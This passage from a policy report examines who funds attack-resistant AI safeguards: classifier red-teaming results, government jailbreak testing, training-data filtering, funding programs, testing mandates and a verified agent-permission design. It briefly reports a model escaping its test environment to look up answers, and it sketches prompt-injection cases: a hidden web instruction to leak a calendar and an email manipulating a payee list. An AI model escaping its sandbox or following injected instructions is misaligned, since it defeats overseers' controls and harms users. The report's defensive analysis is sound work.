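Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models range from level 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. If a developer wrote a policy in English, had a black-box model interpret it and attacked the system with automated tools, the specification would be at level 2 and the verifier at about level 4, with no explicit world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want verifiers at level 8 or above, which can at least calculate how much of the range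 of possible situations they have not yet covered.

They also list simpler projects that could succeed early, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in permitted places. These projects mostly concern conventional software and hardware, where engineers can write exact specifications. The closer a project comes to verifying a general-purpose assistant, the more it depends on a world model that nobody has built.

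### Can the world model be good enough?

Critics can object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed probability falls to 37 percent after 1,000 steps. Keeping it at 99 percent would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. Engineers must also know this upper limit on the error rate, and learned models often assign high confidence to wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations.

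Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate understanding of the world, so if such an AI is possible, a good enough world model should be possible too. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs a model accurate enough to find one plan that works, while a verifier needs one that covers every plan that might cause harm. The dangerous AI's understanding might also be in a form that people cannot inspect.

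Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and outside experts could then examine and challenge the assumptions, which is a real advantage, but the assumptions could still be wrong. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned world models that engineers could analyze formally, but this is still mostly a research agenda.

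People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a range of possible human behavior and requiring safety for all of it. That could work for a car, which can keep its distance from pedestrians whatever they do. For a chatbot, the range would have to include users who want to cause harm. If it includes anything a user might do with an answer, a great deal of ordinary chemistry counts as unsafe. If it is limited to well-intentioned users, the guarantee no longer covers misuse.

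Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the proof work and to help write specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. Making proofs easier to produce would not by itself provide a definition of harm or a reliable model of how people will use an answer.

### The steps that a proof leaves out

Bloomfield and Rushby regard Guaranteed Safe AI as an exception among AI safety proposals because it takes formal assurance seriously. The corporate and national frameworks they examined relied on weaker methods, such as red teaming, and on responding to problems by adjusting the model that had failed. But Bloomfield and Rushby think Guaranteed Safe AI addresses only three of the eight steps that engineers follow for critical systems such as aircraft controls.

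In those eight steps, engineers describe the environment, state what the system should do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, check that the requirements deal with the hazards, specify how the system will work, verify it, and make an overall case that it is safe. Guaranteed Safe AI covers the environment, the safety requirements and verification. Bloomfield and Rushby think the search for hazards, the check on the requirements and the overall case are the hardest and most failure-prone steps, and want developers to address them explicitly.

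They concede that the proposal may include the other steps implicitly. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the public should help decide which risks are acceptable, and that outsiders should be able to audit the specifications. Their monitors could also catch some hazards the designers missed. But none of this provides a systematic way to find hazards before the system is in use.

General-purpose models make that search harder because their developers do not know where customers will use them. US aviation regulators certify software only as part of a particular aircraft, so the software's engineers can ask what would happen if a given sensor on that aircraft failed. A language model's developer has to leave many such questions to the companies that build products with the model.

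The invoice-processing agent shows why the omitted steps matter. Engineers might correctly prove that the payment program pays only suppliers on the approved list. But if the agent can also update that list, an email could cause it to add a criminal, whom the payment program would then pay while still meeting its specification. Engineers would have to notice that attackers could exploit the list before they could write a requirement to protect it.

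## Who pays for AI safeguards that withstand attackers today?

AI companies pay for most of the safeguards on their own models, and since 2025 a few of them have built stronger protection than most customers ask for. This stronger protection covers only a few subjects, mainly hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and its strength varies greatly between companies. Public money goes mostly to testing these safeguards and to research that is not yet close to a working product.

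### Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the main model when it is about to give dangerous help. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution," a written description of what to allow and block. The published versions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

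Anthropic's tests look for *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that defeat a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. Someone trying to make a weapon would have many questions, so a trick that works only once is much less useful. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic ran a bounty program in which outsiders spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) trying to get answers to ten questions.

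*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that that first system added 23 percent to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38 percent of real users' requests. Further attacks also revealed weaknesses in its design, so Anthropic developed three successors.

Red teamers tried to get the new systems to answer eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The table compares the results. Its first row shows a later version of the original design, adjusted to refuse less.

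| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost (original design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, which checks questions and answers separately | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
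| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version needs little extra computation because its first stage is a simple calculation on internal activity that the main model produces anyway. This stage sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier. The system refused 1 request in 2,000 during a month of trials on real traffic. That figure includes justified refusals, so the rate of wrongful ones must be lower.

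Red teamers attacked the final version for about 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack worked on all eight questions.

The savings are clear, but the gain in security over the original design is less certain. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but if attempts were independent, there would still be a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The bounty program also didn't include every kind of attacker. Experts outside it, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although nobody in the program had.

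Even a successful attack may get poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on a model answering difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find methods that reduce the score less.

Judging by these figures, a large AI company can easily afford to run such a system. If the original 23 percent is a fair baseline, the final version adds less than 1 percent to the cost of running a model. At $200 an hour, 1,736 hours of attacks would cost about $350,000, or less than half a percent of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The largest expense is probably the researchers' own time, which Anthropic has not priced.

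### How long the safeguards hold against experts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023, partly by attacking their safeguards. Its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers they obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model with no safeguards.

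The effort needed to defeat safeguards has risen sharply for some models. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards with a publicly known method, but more than seven hours and a new method to defeat the second's. A novice would probably need far longer.

But the improvement is mostly in biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found models that answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Biology may be easier to protect because some of the most dangerous requests have few harmless uses, so a company can block them without annoying many customers.

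Models' capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort and money a company puts into them.

Later testing found even larger differences between companies. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI broke the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for far less.

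The best AI safeguards therefore fall between product-grade and adversarial-grade. They stop casual users and many determined amateurs. But experts at the UK AI Security Institute defeated one of the better-protected AI systems in about a working day, while the HACMS red team could not compromise the rebuilt quadcopter in six weeks. A hostile state could also easily afford the estimated $14,000. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

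### One model, two levels of access

In 2026, Anthropic began selling one model with two levels of safeguards. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. Organizations doing defensive security or biomedical research can currently apply to use Mythos through verification programs, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

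Harmless and malicious users may type the same question, and verification helps the company tell them apart because it knows more about who is asking. But verified accounts also become a new target, because an attacker who takes one over gets the less restricted model.

The commercial benefit of Anthropic's safeguards was obvious from the start, because without them the company would have had a leading model that it was unwilling to sell widely. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had considered the model too dangerous for general release with any existing safeguards and had given it to only a handful of organizations. Less than three months later, on June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

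Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The public could not use Fable 5 again until July 1.

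Anthropic considered the bypass minor because much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

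Fable 5's safeguards already had a wide safety margin, meaning Anthropic knowingly set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Webteractive's *Claude Fable 5 lands the first Mythos-class model for everyone* reports that they affected under 5 percent of sessions. Even a rate well below 5 percent could annoy far more users than the 1 refusal in 2,000 requests that Cunningham and colleagues measured, although the first figure counts sessions, which can each contain many requests.

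Anthropic has been reducing this burden on customers ever since. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent, while still barring subjects such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks most research-level biology questions and many cybersecurity questions, passing them to an older, less capable Claude model. But it is 55 percent less likely than Fable 5.1 to block a safe request (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*).

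Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Customers therefore pay nothing extra for the stronger safeguards, and some go through an application process to avoid them.

### Taking knowledge out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot could not rely on classifiers, because it publishes its models' weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without classifiers and cheaply remove its training to refuse. The company also cannot fix weaknesses in copies that people already have.

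Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had little protection against misuse for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) summarizes the tests that the UK institute and CAISI ran together in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. K3 helped with offensive operations without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

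Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. A jailbreak cannot bring out a skill the model never learned. Moonshot measured the effect by training a similar version with that material left in. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's test, in which models exploit real software flaws.

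| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot gave up first place among these models in a skill that legitimate security teams also want. But the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model can still exploit most of the flaws in the test. General programming ability seems to have remained intact. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent.

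The cuts may also be reversible, since someone with the weights and enough hacking data could try to train the skill back in. The UK institute described the evidence for this kind of filtering as early and thought it unclear how precise it could be. Moonshot's stated goal was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," which allows a model that is very good at hacking as long as others are better.

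### Why did these companies pay?

Ordinary customers are the least plausible group to be paying for these safeguards. They notice wrongful refusals, which both the August changes and Fable 5.2 reduced. Few people choose a chatbot because it refuses to help others make weapons. Some business customers may prefer a supplier unlikely to be involved in a disaster, but they would have trouble comparing safeguards, much as buyers before the Orange Book could not see covert channels.

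Safeguards can still make money indirectly if a company will not or cannot release a model without them. Fable is the clearest case, because better safeguards let Anthropic sell a very capable model that it would otherwise have chosen not to release. Amazon had a similar reason for verifying its authorization engine, since proof let engineers release improvements sooner.

Anthropic thought it needed safeguards because its safety policy, first published in 2023, committed it to stronger protections as its models became more dangerous. The policy reflects a fear of catastrophe, which also explains why the classifiers began with weapons of mass destruction rather than more common misuse, such as fraud. But the policy is Anthropic's own, and the company can change it under commercial pressure.

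Governments have now given companies another reason to pay for safeguards. A company that followed Lampson's rule would normally ignore harm to strangers. The June order turned a possible harm to strangers into an immediate loss for Anthropic, which could not sell Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. The order can't explain the original classifiers, which are more than a year older, or the doubling of staff before the launch. It probably helps explain why Anthropic then accepted more wrongful refusals in order to fix a bypass that it considered minor.

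Moonshot also had political reasons to be careful. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that a week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that help find vulnerabilities. Washington was pressuring the company too, and K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up answers online. The Chinese proposal came too late to have caused the cuts, because Moonshot must have chosen its training data earlier, but the company could have expected such restrictions.

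The four companies in FAR.AI's comparison are all American and sell similar products, yet the cost of defeating their safeguards differed a hundredfold. A gap that large should not have existed if customers or the law required strong safeguards, so the companies' own decisions must account for much of it. A funder therefore can't assume that the market will bring the weaker safeguards up to the level of the stronger ones, although another order like the one in June might.

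### What public and philanthropic money pays for

The table lists the main civilian sources with published amounts. They cover different periods, so they cannot simply be added up.

| Source | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year as of 2025 | Testing models, with some research on defenses |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Testing models and developing standards |
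| The Alignment Project, run by the UK institute | £15 million at its launch in July 2025, about £27 million by February 2026 | Research on keeping AI systems under control |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million for the whole program | Proof tools and verified software |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | About $40 million planned in a 2025 call for proposals | Technical safety research, including work on jailbreaks |
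| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million announced in 2025 | Basic research on AI safety |

The two government institutes mainly pay people to find weaknesses rather than build defenses, though finding weaknesses contributes to defenses. The UK institute, CAISI and FAR.AI all attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic could use what they found. The UK institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary.

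The government pays the evaluators, as it did under the Orange Book, and this avoids the main conflict of interest in the Common Criteria. But the testers depend on the companies in other ways. A company can decline to share details of its safeguards, and after the June order Anthropic promised to provide staff and a significant amount of computing power to the US government for testing. The institutes can also examine a model from a company with much weaker safeguards, as they did with Moonshot's Kimi K3, though they could not make Moonshot improve its safeguards.

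Most of the money for building things goes to related problems. The Alignment Project, which also has company backers, mainly addresses AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and only some of that work would help against a human attacker. Safeguarded AI began as an attempt to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice. ARIA changed the program's direction in late 2025 because AI was advancing so quickly, and the program's 2026 funding call is mostly for verified conventional software, which would not determine what questions a chatbot should answer.

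US defense and intelligence agencies started earlier. DARPA's GARD program, which began around 2020, developed defenses against inputs designed to fool machine-learning systems, such as subtly altered images. It also produced testing tools that other researchers could use, and in 2024 DARPA passed results to the Pentagon's AI office. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, began TrojAI in 2019 to detect hidden behavior that an attacker had planted in a model during training, but that program has since ended.

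Their successor at DARPA, SABER, started in 2025 and emphasizes testing. It is building a red team to attack AI systems that the military uses on the battlefield. Comparable funding totals for these three programs are hard to find. None was designed to stop members of the public from misusing a commercial chatbot. The military is mainly concerned with enemies deceiving its own systems.

Philanthropic grants can fund research on jailbreaks directly, but they usually pay for papers and prototypes. A university team can test a new classifier on an open model but not on a month of a company's real traffic, which is how Anthropic learned that its final version refused only 1 request in 2,000. Four leading AI companies and several philanthropies jointly set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million, a small sum by the standards of the companies or HACMS.

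### Where commercial money stops

Companies have paid for strong safeguards where a single misuse could kill many people or provoke government action, and where blocking the subject loses few customers. Biological weapons meet both conditions. Cybersecurity meets only the first, because programmers constantly do harmless work that resembles an attack, and Anthropic's safeguards there have wrongly blocked many requests. Companies have less reason to spend heavily on preventing fraud and harassment, because each case does less harm and requests for help with them are hard to distinguish from ordinary writing tasks.

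Companies also spend less on safeguards when a model's weights are public, because a developer gains little from a defense that any user can remove, though Moonshot did pay for one precaution. The UK institute estimated in its report that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Even a perfect safeguard on Fable might therefore delay widespread access to a dangerous skill by less than a year. The institute still thinks such a delay is valuable because governments and defenders can use the time to prepare.

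There is little sign of a commercial market for safeguards that would withstand a well-funded state. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it aims to make attacks difficult and fix the serious ones quickly. This policy is sensible for a company with a product to sell, but it gives the company less reason to fund years of research into a safeguard that would not need fixing.

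The most important missing figure is company spending, since no leading AI company publishes a separate budget for safeguards against misuse. Anthropic doubled its staff on cybersecurity safeguards but did not give the starting number, and it has not published how much revenue it loses to wrongful refusals. Nobody has published a reliable count of how often real attackers succeed. Without such figures, an outside funder cannot easily tell whether a grant would pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

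## How should funders apply the precedent?

Governments have paid for secure software mainly by running research programs, buying products, certifying or mandating a level of security, and supporting open tools. Research produced the strongest components, while mandates spread security the most, though usually at a modest level. Funders of AI safeguards should plan for adoption from the start, because good research has rarely led to wide use by itself.

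| Way of paying | What success depended on | Does this hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Research with repeated red-team tests | A clear test of failure and a system that researchers could rebuild | Mostly, for the software around a model; only partly for refusals |
| Buying a top tier | A buyer big enough to change what vendors build | Only for products made mainly for governments |
| Certification or mandates | An authority that can keep products off the market, and tests that measure the right thing | The authority is plausible; the tests are immature |
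| Long-term support for open tools | A funder who stays after the first success | Not yet, though the cost is modest |

### Research with repeated attacks

HACMS gave convincing results because failure was easy to recognize and the red team attacked both the original vehicles and the rebuilt ones. A funder could test a sandbox or a permission system for AI agents in the same way. Red teams can also compare a chatbot's refusals before and after a change, but engineers have no exact specification of refusal that they could prove the chatbot meets.

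It was then hard to find users for the HACMS tools, although adoption has since improved. *Provable Security*, a Pentagon presentation (Shull, 2026), counts more than 20 cases in which DARPA's formal-methods research moved into military acquisition programs. The remaining obstacles it lists include a shortage of experts, a belief that the methods cost too much, and a lack of policies that reward adoption. The Senate Armed Services Committee has directed the Pentagon to write a strategy for getting the tools into production.

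The closest current program for AI is AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and CAISI. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), argues that industry neglects the security problems of military AI because they lack "immediate commercial payoff." DARPA wants agent sandboxes that are provably secure by design, and defenses against AI systems that launch thousands of probing attacks per second. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen agencies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January. Their early involvement could make adoption more likely than it was for HACMS, although attending the workshop did not commit them to using the results.

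### Buying a top tier

The US government never committed to large purchases of high-assurance operating systems. Digital cancelled the VAX kernel because it saw too few customers, and NSA adopted LOCK only as a mail guard. Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products. It is probably also too small to change the leading AI companies' main products.

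A government can still create a market for something it needs more than others do. For example, DARPA wants agents that can work with files at several classification levels without leaking secrets, which is close to the problem the Air Force gave Anderson's panel in 1972. Agencies could commit to buying such agents if they pass a red-team test. They should also try the agents with ordinary staff early, since awkward multilevel rules drove away the Orange Book's customers.

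Funders could also use payment terms to encourage security. Experts told the National Academies that security flaws had no perceptible effect on a defense contractor's market position. The National Academies suggest tying suppliers' revenue partly to assurance, and describe Amazon's cloud contracts, which set minimum service levels and penalties for missing them. An agency could similarly pay an AI company less if a red team defeated its safeguards in fewer than an agreed number of hours.

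### Certifying or requiring it

Vendors sought C2 ratings in large numbers once agencies had to use C2 systems. A 2021 executive order had a similar effect. It required companies that sell software to the government to attest that they follow secure development practices, and the National Academies credit it with increasing the number of vendors that follow them. Both rules set requirements that most vendors could meet, and neither produced adversarial-grade software.

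Secure chips show that a demanding requirement can work. Passport authorities and payment networks could refuse a chip, and laboratories knew how to attack one and score the result. The US government could enforce a similar requirement for AI, since it showed in June 2026 that it could take a model off the market. Scoring attacks on AI is further off, because testers can measure how long a jailbreak takes to find but have no settled way to turn that time into a pass mark.

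A mandate can also leave too much of the work to reviewers. The National Academies warn that assurance cannot be "audited in," because relying on reviewers to find every problem delays projects and still lets flawed software through. A rule for AI should therefore make developers produce evidence that their safeguards withstand attackers, and should have outsiders try to refute it.

### The 2026 proposals for mandatory testing

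The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most powerful AI models cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the state Senate went further in July, voting to require independent testing as part of an economic development bill. The House version has no such provision, and the bill lapses if the two chambers do not agree by January 5.

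In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules that would require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose the results. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The government would be able to block or delay a dangerous model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory.

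Amodei outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators embedded in the companies with access like that of employees. It would also limit how fast AI systems can be used to build their successors, and pace AI development more generally. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. Terry (2026) reports an unfriendly reception outside the company in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Anthropic would benefit commercially from a testing rule, since its safeguards are among the strongest and some competitors would have to spend more to catch up. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but it does not make the idea wrong.

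The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's competing proposal describes in much more detail how federal law would override state law than how to measure risks, set thresholds or organize the assessors. The institute expects policymakers to have to do much of that work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of AI companies' safety and security practices, and outside funders could start supporting this work now. They could fund a scoring table for jailbreaks, like the one used in Common Criteria vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), with points for the attacker's time, expertise and equipment. They could also fund training for assessors. New validators for the US Common Criteria scheme needed one to two years of training, so a government that waits for a law to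 pass before training assessors may have nobody to enforce it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to make sure that evaluators have enough funding and access. But if each developer picks and pays its own evaluator, AI testing will have the same conflict of interest as Common Criteria testing.

### Staying after the first success

After CSIRO dropped the seL4 group, the verification team had to raise money for one proof at a time. AI software changes faster than a microkernel, so its proofs will need repairs more often. Even with AI tools, somebody has to review the changes and answer bug reports.

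Philanthropies can pay for this work because they do not need a return, but they are not always reliable. *Why AI safety should be for profit* says that the FTX Future Fund granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before it collapsed in 2022. A funder can reduce this risk by giving an independent foundation several years of maintenance money at the start.

### Does AI differ too much?

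HACMS researchers could take a quadcopter apart and rewrite most of its code, but outsiders cannot do that with the leading AI models because a few companies own them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how safety research has also moved from universities into those companies and well-funded nonprofits.

HACMS researchers developed their methods on an open quadcopter, and Boeing's own engineers then used them to rebuild the proprietary Little Bird helicopter. AI researchers could likewise start with open models and have a company's staff apply the results to its own models. DARPA could pay Boeing to cooperate, and Boeing wanted military customers. A philanthropy has less influence, so it should get a company's agreement before the research begins. AI Forge promises university teams access to leading models and the computing power to study them, which ordinary grants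 don't provide.

Red teams need permission as well as access. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix the ones they learn about. A grant agreement could include a reporting channel and a promise not to sue or ban the testers.

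The slow pace of evaluation is a harder problem. Common Criteria evaluations at EAL4 took 9 to 25 months in the 2000s. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. At that pace, the company would release about 22 more during a nine-month evaluation.

Funders can put the slow, expensive work into parts that rarely change, such as a permission system that can stay the same when the company replaces the model behind it. The National Academies recommend building an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is secure, out of reusable arguments about each component. Engineers then need to redo only the arguments that a change affects, preferably with automatic checks. Developers would still have to retest refusals for every new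 model. Amodei's law might give them time for some of this work, since he suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A six-week assessment like those in HACMS would fit into that period.

Armies bought security for themselves, while safeguards against misuse mostly protect strangers, so customers are unlikely to pay for better refusals. The builders are more alike, because defense contractors, like AI companies, did not suffer much from flaws in their products. In both cases, the state has to give the builder a reason to prevent flaws, through a contract, a legal requirement or liability for damage. The difference between buyers is smaller for AI agents, because a company that lets an agent handle its payments needs safeguards to protect its own money.

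Finally, the government's goals may differ from the public's needs. Secrecy slowed the spread of earlier government work, beginning with the Ware Report, which was at first available only to the national security community. Military agencies may also want models that help with hacking or weapons. DARPA's guide defines AI control as getting systems to carry out human intent reliably, and HACMS assumed that a legitimate operator could give any order. Research in this tradition could produce AI that resists enemies and obeys its operator but is no better at refusing harmful requests.

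Governments can get less restricted models without weakening everyone's safeguards. Anthropic already sells the same model with two levels of restriction, and an agency could use the less restricted one. Philanthropic and civilian funders can require grantees to publish their tools and proofs, delaying only the details of attacks that still work. These funders should be more cautious about joint projects in which a military partner can decide what to publish.

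### What should a philanthropy leave to companies?

The basic argument for funding only what companies will not is that grants for other work may replace company spending. A company has reason to improve its safeguards until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. If a grant pays for part of that work, the company can spend less. Delaney and Guest argue in *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps* that governments and philanthropists should fill the gaps. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* adds that companies have incentives to prefer safety solutions that improve their finances. ARM Fund has an interest in this conclusion because it raises money for independent grants, but the difference in protection between biology and other subjects supports it.

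Work is often neglected because nobody plans to use it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company cuts its own spending on better classifiers by 75 cents for every dollar of grants. Each grant dollar then adds 25 cents of work, and if the company has a 90 percent chance of using the result, the expected value of the work used is 22.5 cents. A dollar for a project that no company would fund adds a full dollar of work, but with a 20 percent chance of adoption, the expected value of the work used is only 20 cents. The neglected project becomes the better choice once its chance of adoption exceeds 22.5 percent, or at a lower chance if it prevents more harm per dollar.

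The gaps may also close without any grants. Davies notes that companies' own investment produced the recent improvement in safeguards. Companies could extend that work to fraud or other subjects if a scandal or a new law gave them a reason. A grant for the same work might then only make the improvement happen sooner. That could be worthwhile if many people would otherwise be harmed in the meantime, but the funder should not count it as a permanent gain.

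Good candidates for funding include work that companies have little reason to do themselves, such as developing safeguards for open models that any user can modify, maintaining tools that their competitors use for free, or paying for independent attacks whose results they cannot control. Common methods for scoring attacks are also good candidates because every tester could use them. Better classifiers for a leading company's own product are weaker candidates, unless the grantee publishes them in a form that companies with weaker safeguards can adopt.

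Existing philanthropic programs are fairly flexible. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered funding that ranged from small grants to pay for using AI models to seed money for new research organizations. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) seeks basic research because scientists do not yet understand what makes AI systems trustworthy. But both programs fund research, and the stages after research were harder to fund for high-assurance software.

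A philanthropy that funds a standard mainly risks repeating A1, a demanding standard that few vendors tried to meet. *Why AI safety should be for profit* argues that businesses avoid such mistakes because customers quickly tell them what is useful, while nonprofits can spend years on work that only sounds good to funders. This is a fair criticism of grants with no intended user. But customers mostly report what bothers them, such as wrongful refusals, and seldom notice whether a safeguard would stop a skilled attacker. A funder therefore needs a red team to test the product's security, as well as a real user to show whether it is practical.

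### A grant for agent permissions

Suppose a philanthropy wants to fund a verified permission system for AI agents. The system sits between an agent and its tools and checks each request against the customer's policies, much as Amazon's authorization engine does. Amazon already offers Cedar, an open-source language for such policies, so the grantee should first try to build on existing work.

The specification could start with two rules:

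- The system allows a request if, and only if, at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.
- If an agent starts a helper agent, permissions(helper) ⊆ permissions(parent), meaning that the helper can do nothing that its parent could not.

The specification would also have to require that agents cannot edit the policies or pretend to be someone else, and that the system records each decision before a tool runs.

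For example, an office agent is allowed to read the calendar and email colleagues, but not outsiders. It starts a helper to research hotels, and the helper visits a web page with hidden instructions to send the calendar to a stranger. The helper cannot email the stranger because the agent that started it lacked that permission. The helper could still send colleagues a misleading message, and the proof would not help if the customer had allowed email to anyone.

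DARPA warns that checking every action in advance may make agents too slow, and suggests requiring immediate approval only for high-stakes actions. Checks against simple policies should not cause this problem, since Amazon's engine is already fast enough for a whole cloud business. Checks by people or other AI models would cause delays, but the customer could reserve them for large payments and similar decisions.

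The philanthropy should find the first user before it pays for any proofs. A company that sells agents to businesses would be suitable because its customers would benefit directly. The company should agree to provide engineers, test the new system on real requests alongside its current one, and publish the results. The grant could place formal-methods engineers in the company, as the National Academies recommend for defense programs. These engineers would need colleagues who know how customers use agents. The US Army spent more than $100 million modernizing its artillery software, with few tangible results, after choosing contractors for their technical skills and giving too little weight to their knowledge of artillery.

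The red team would work in three six-week rounds. It would first attack the company's existing agent to establish a baseline, then attack the new system with full access to the source code. In the last round, the testers would replace the AI model with a program that sends any request they like. This is equivalent to giving the HACMS red team control of the camera software, and it does not require access to any company's model weights.

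The table gives a rough budget, using costs from earlier projects and assumed rates of pay.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, code and proofs | 3,000 lines at $700, the highest figure for seL4 | $2.1 million |
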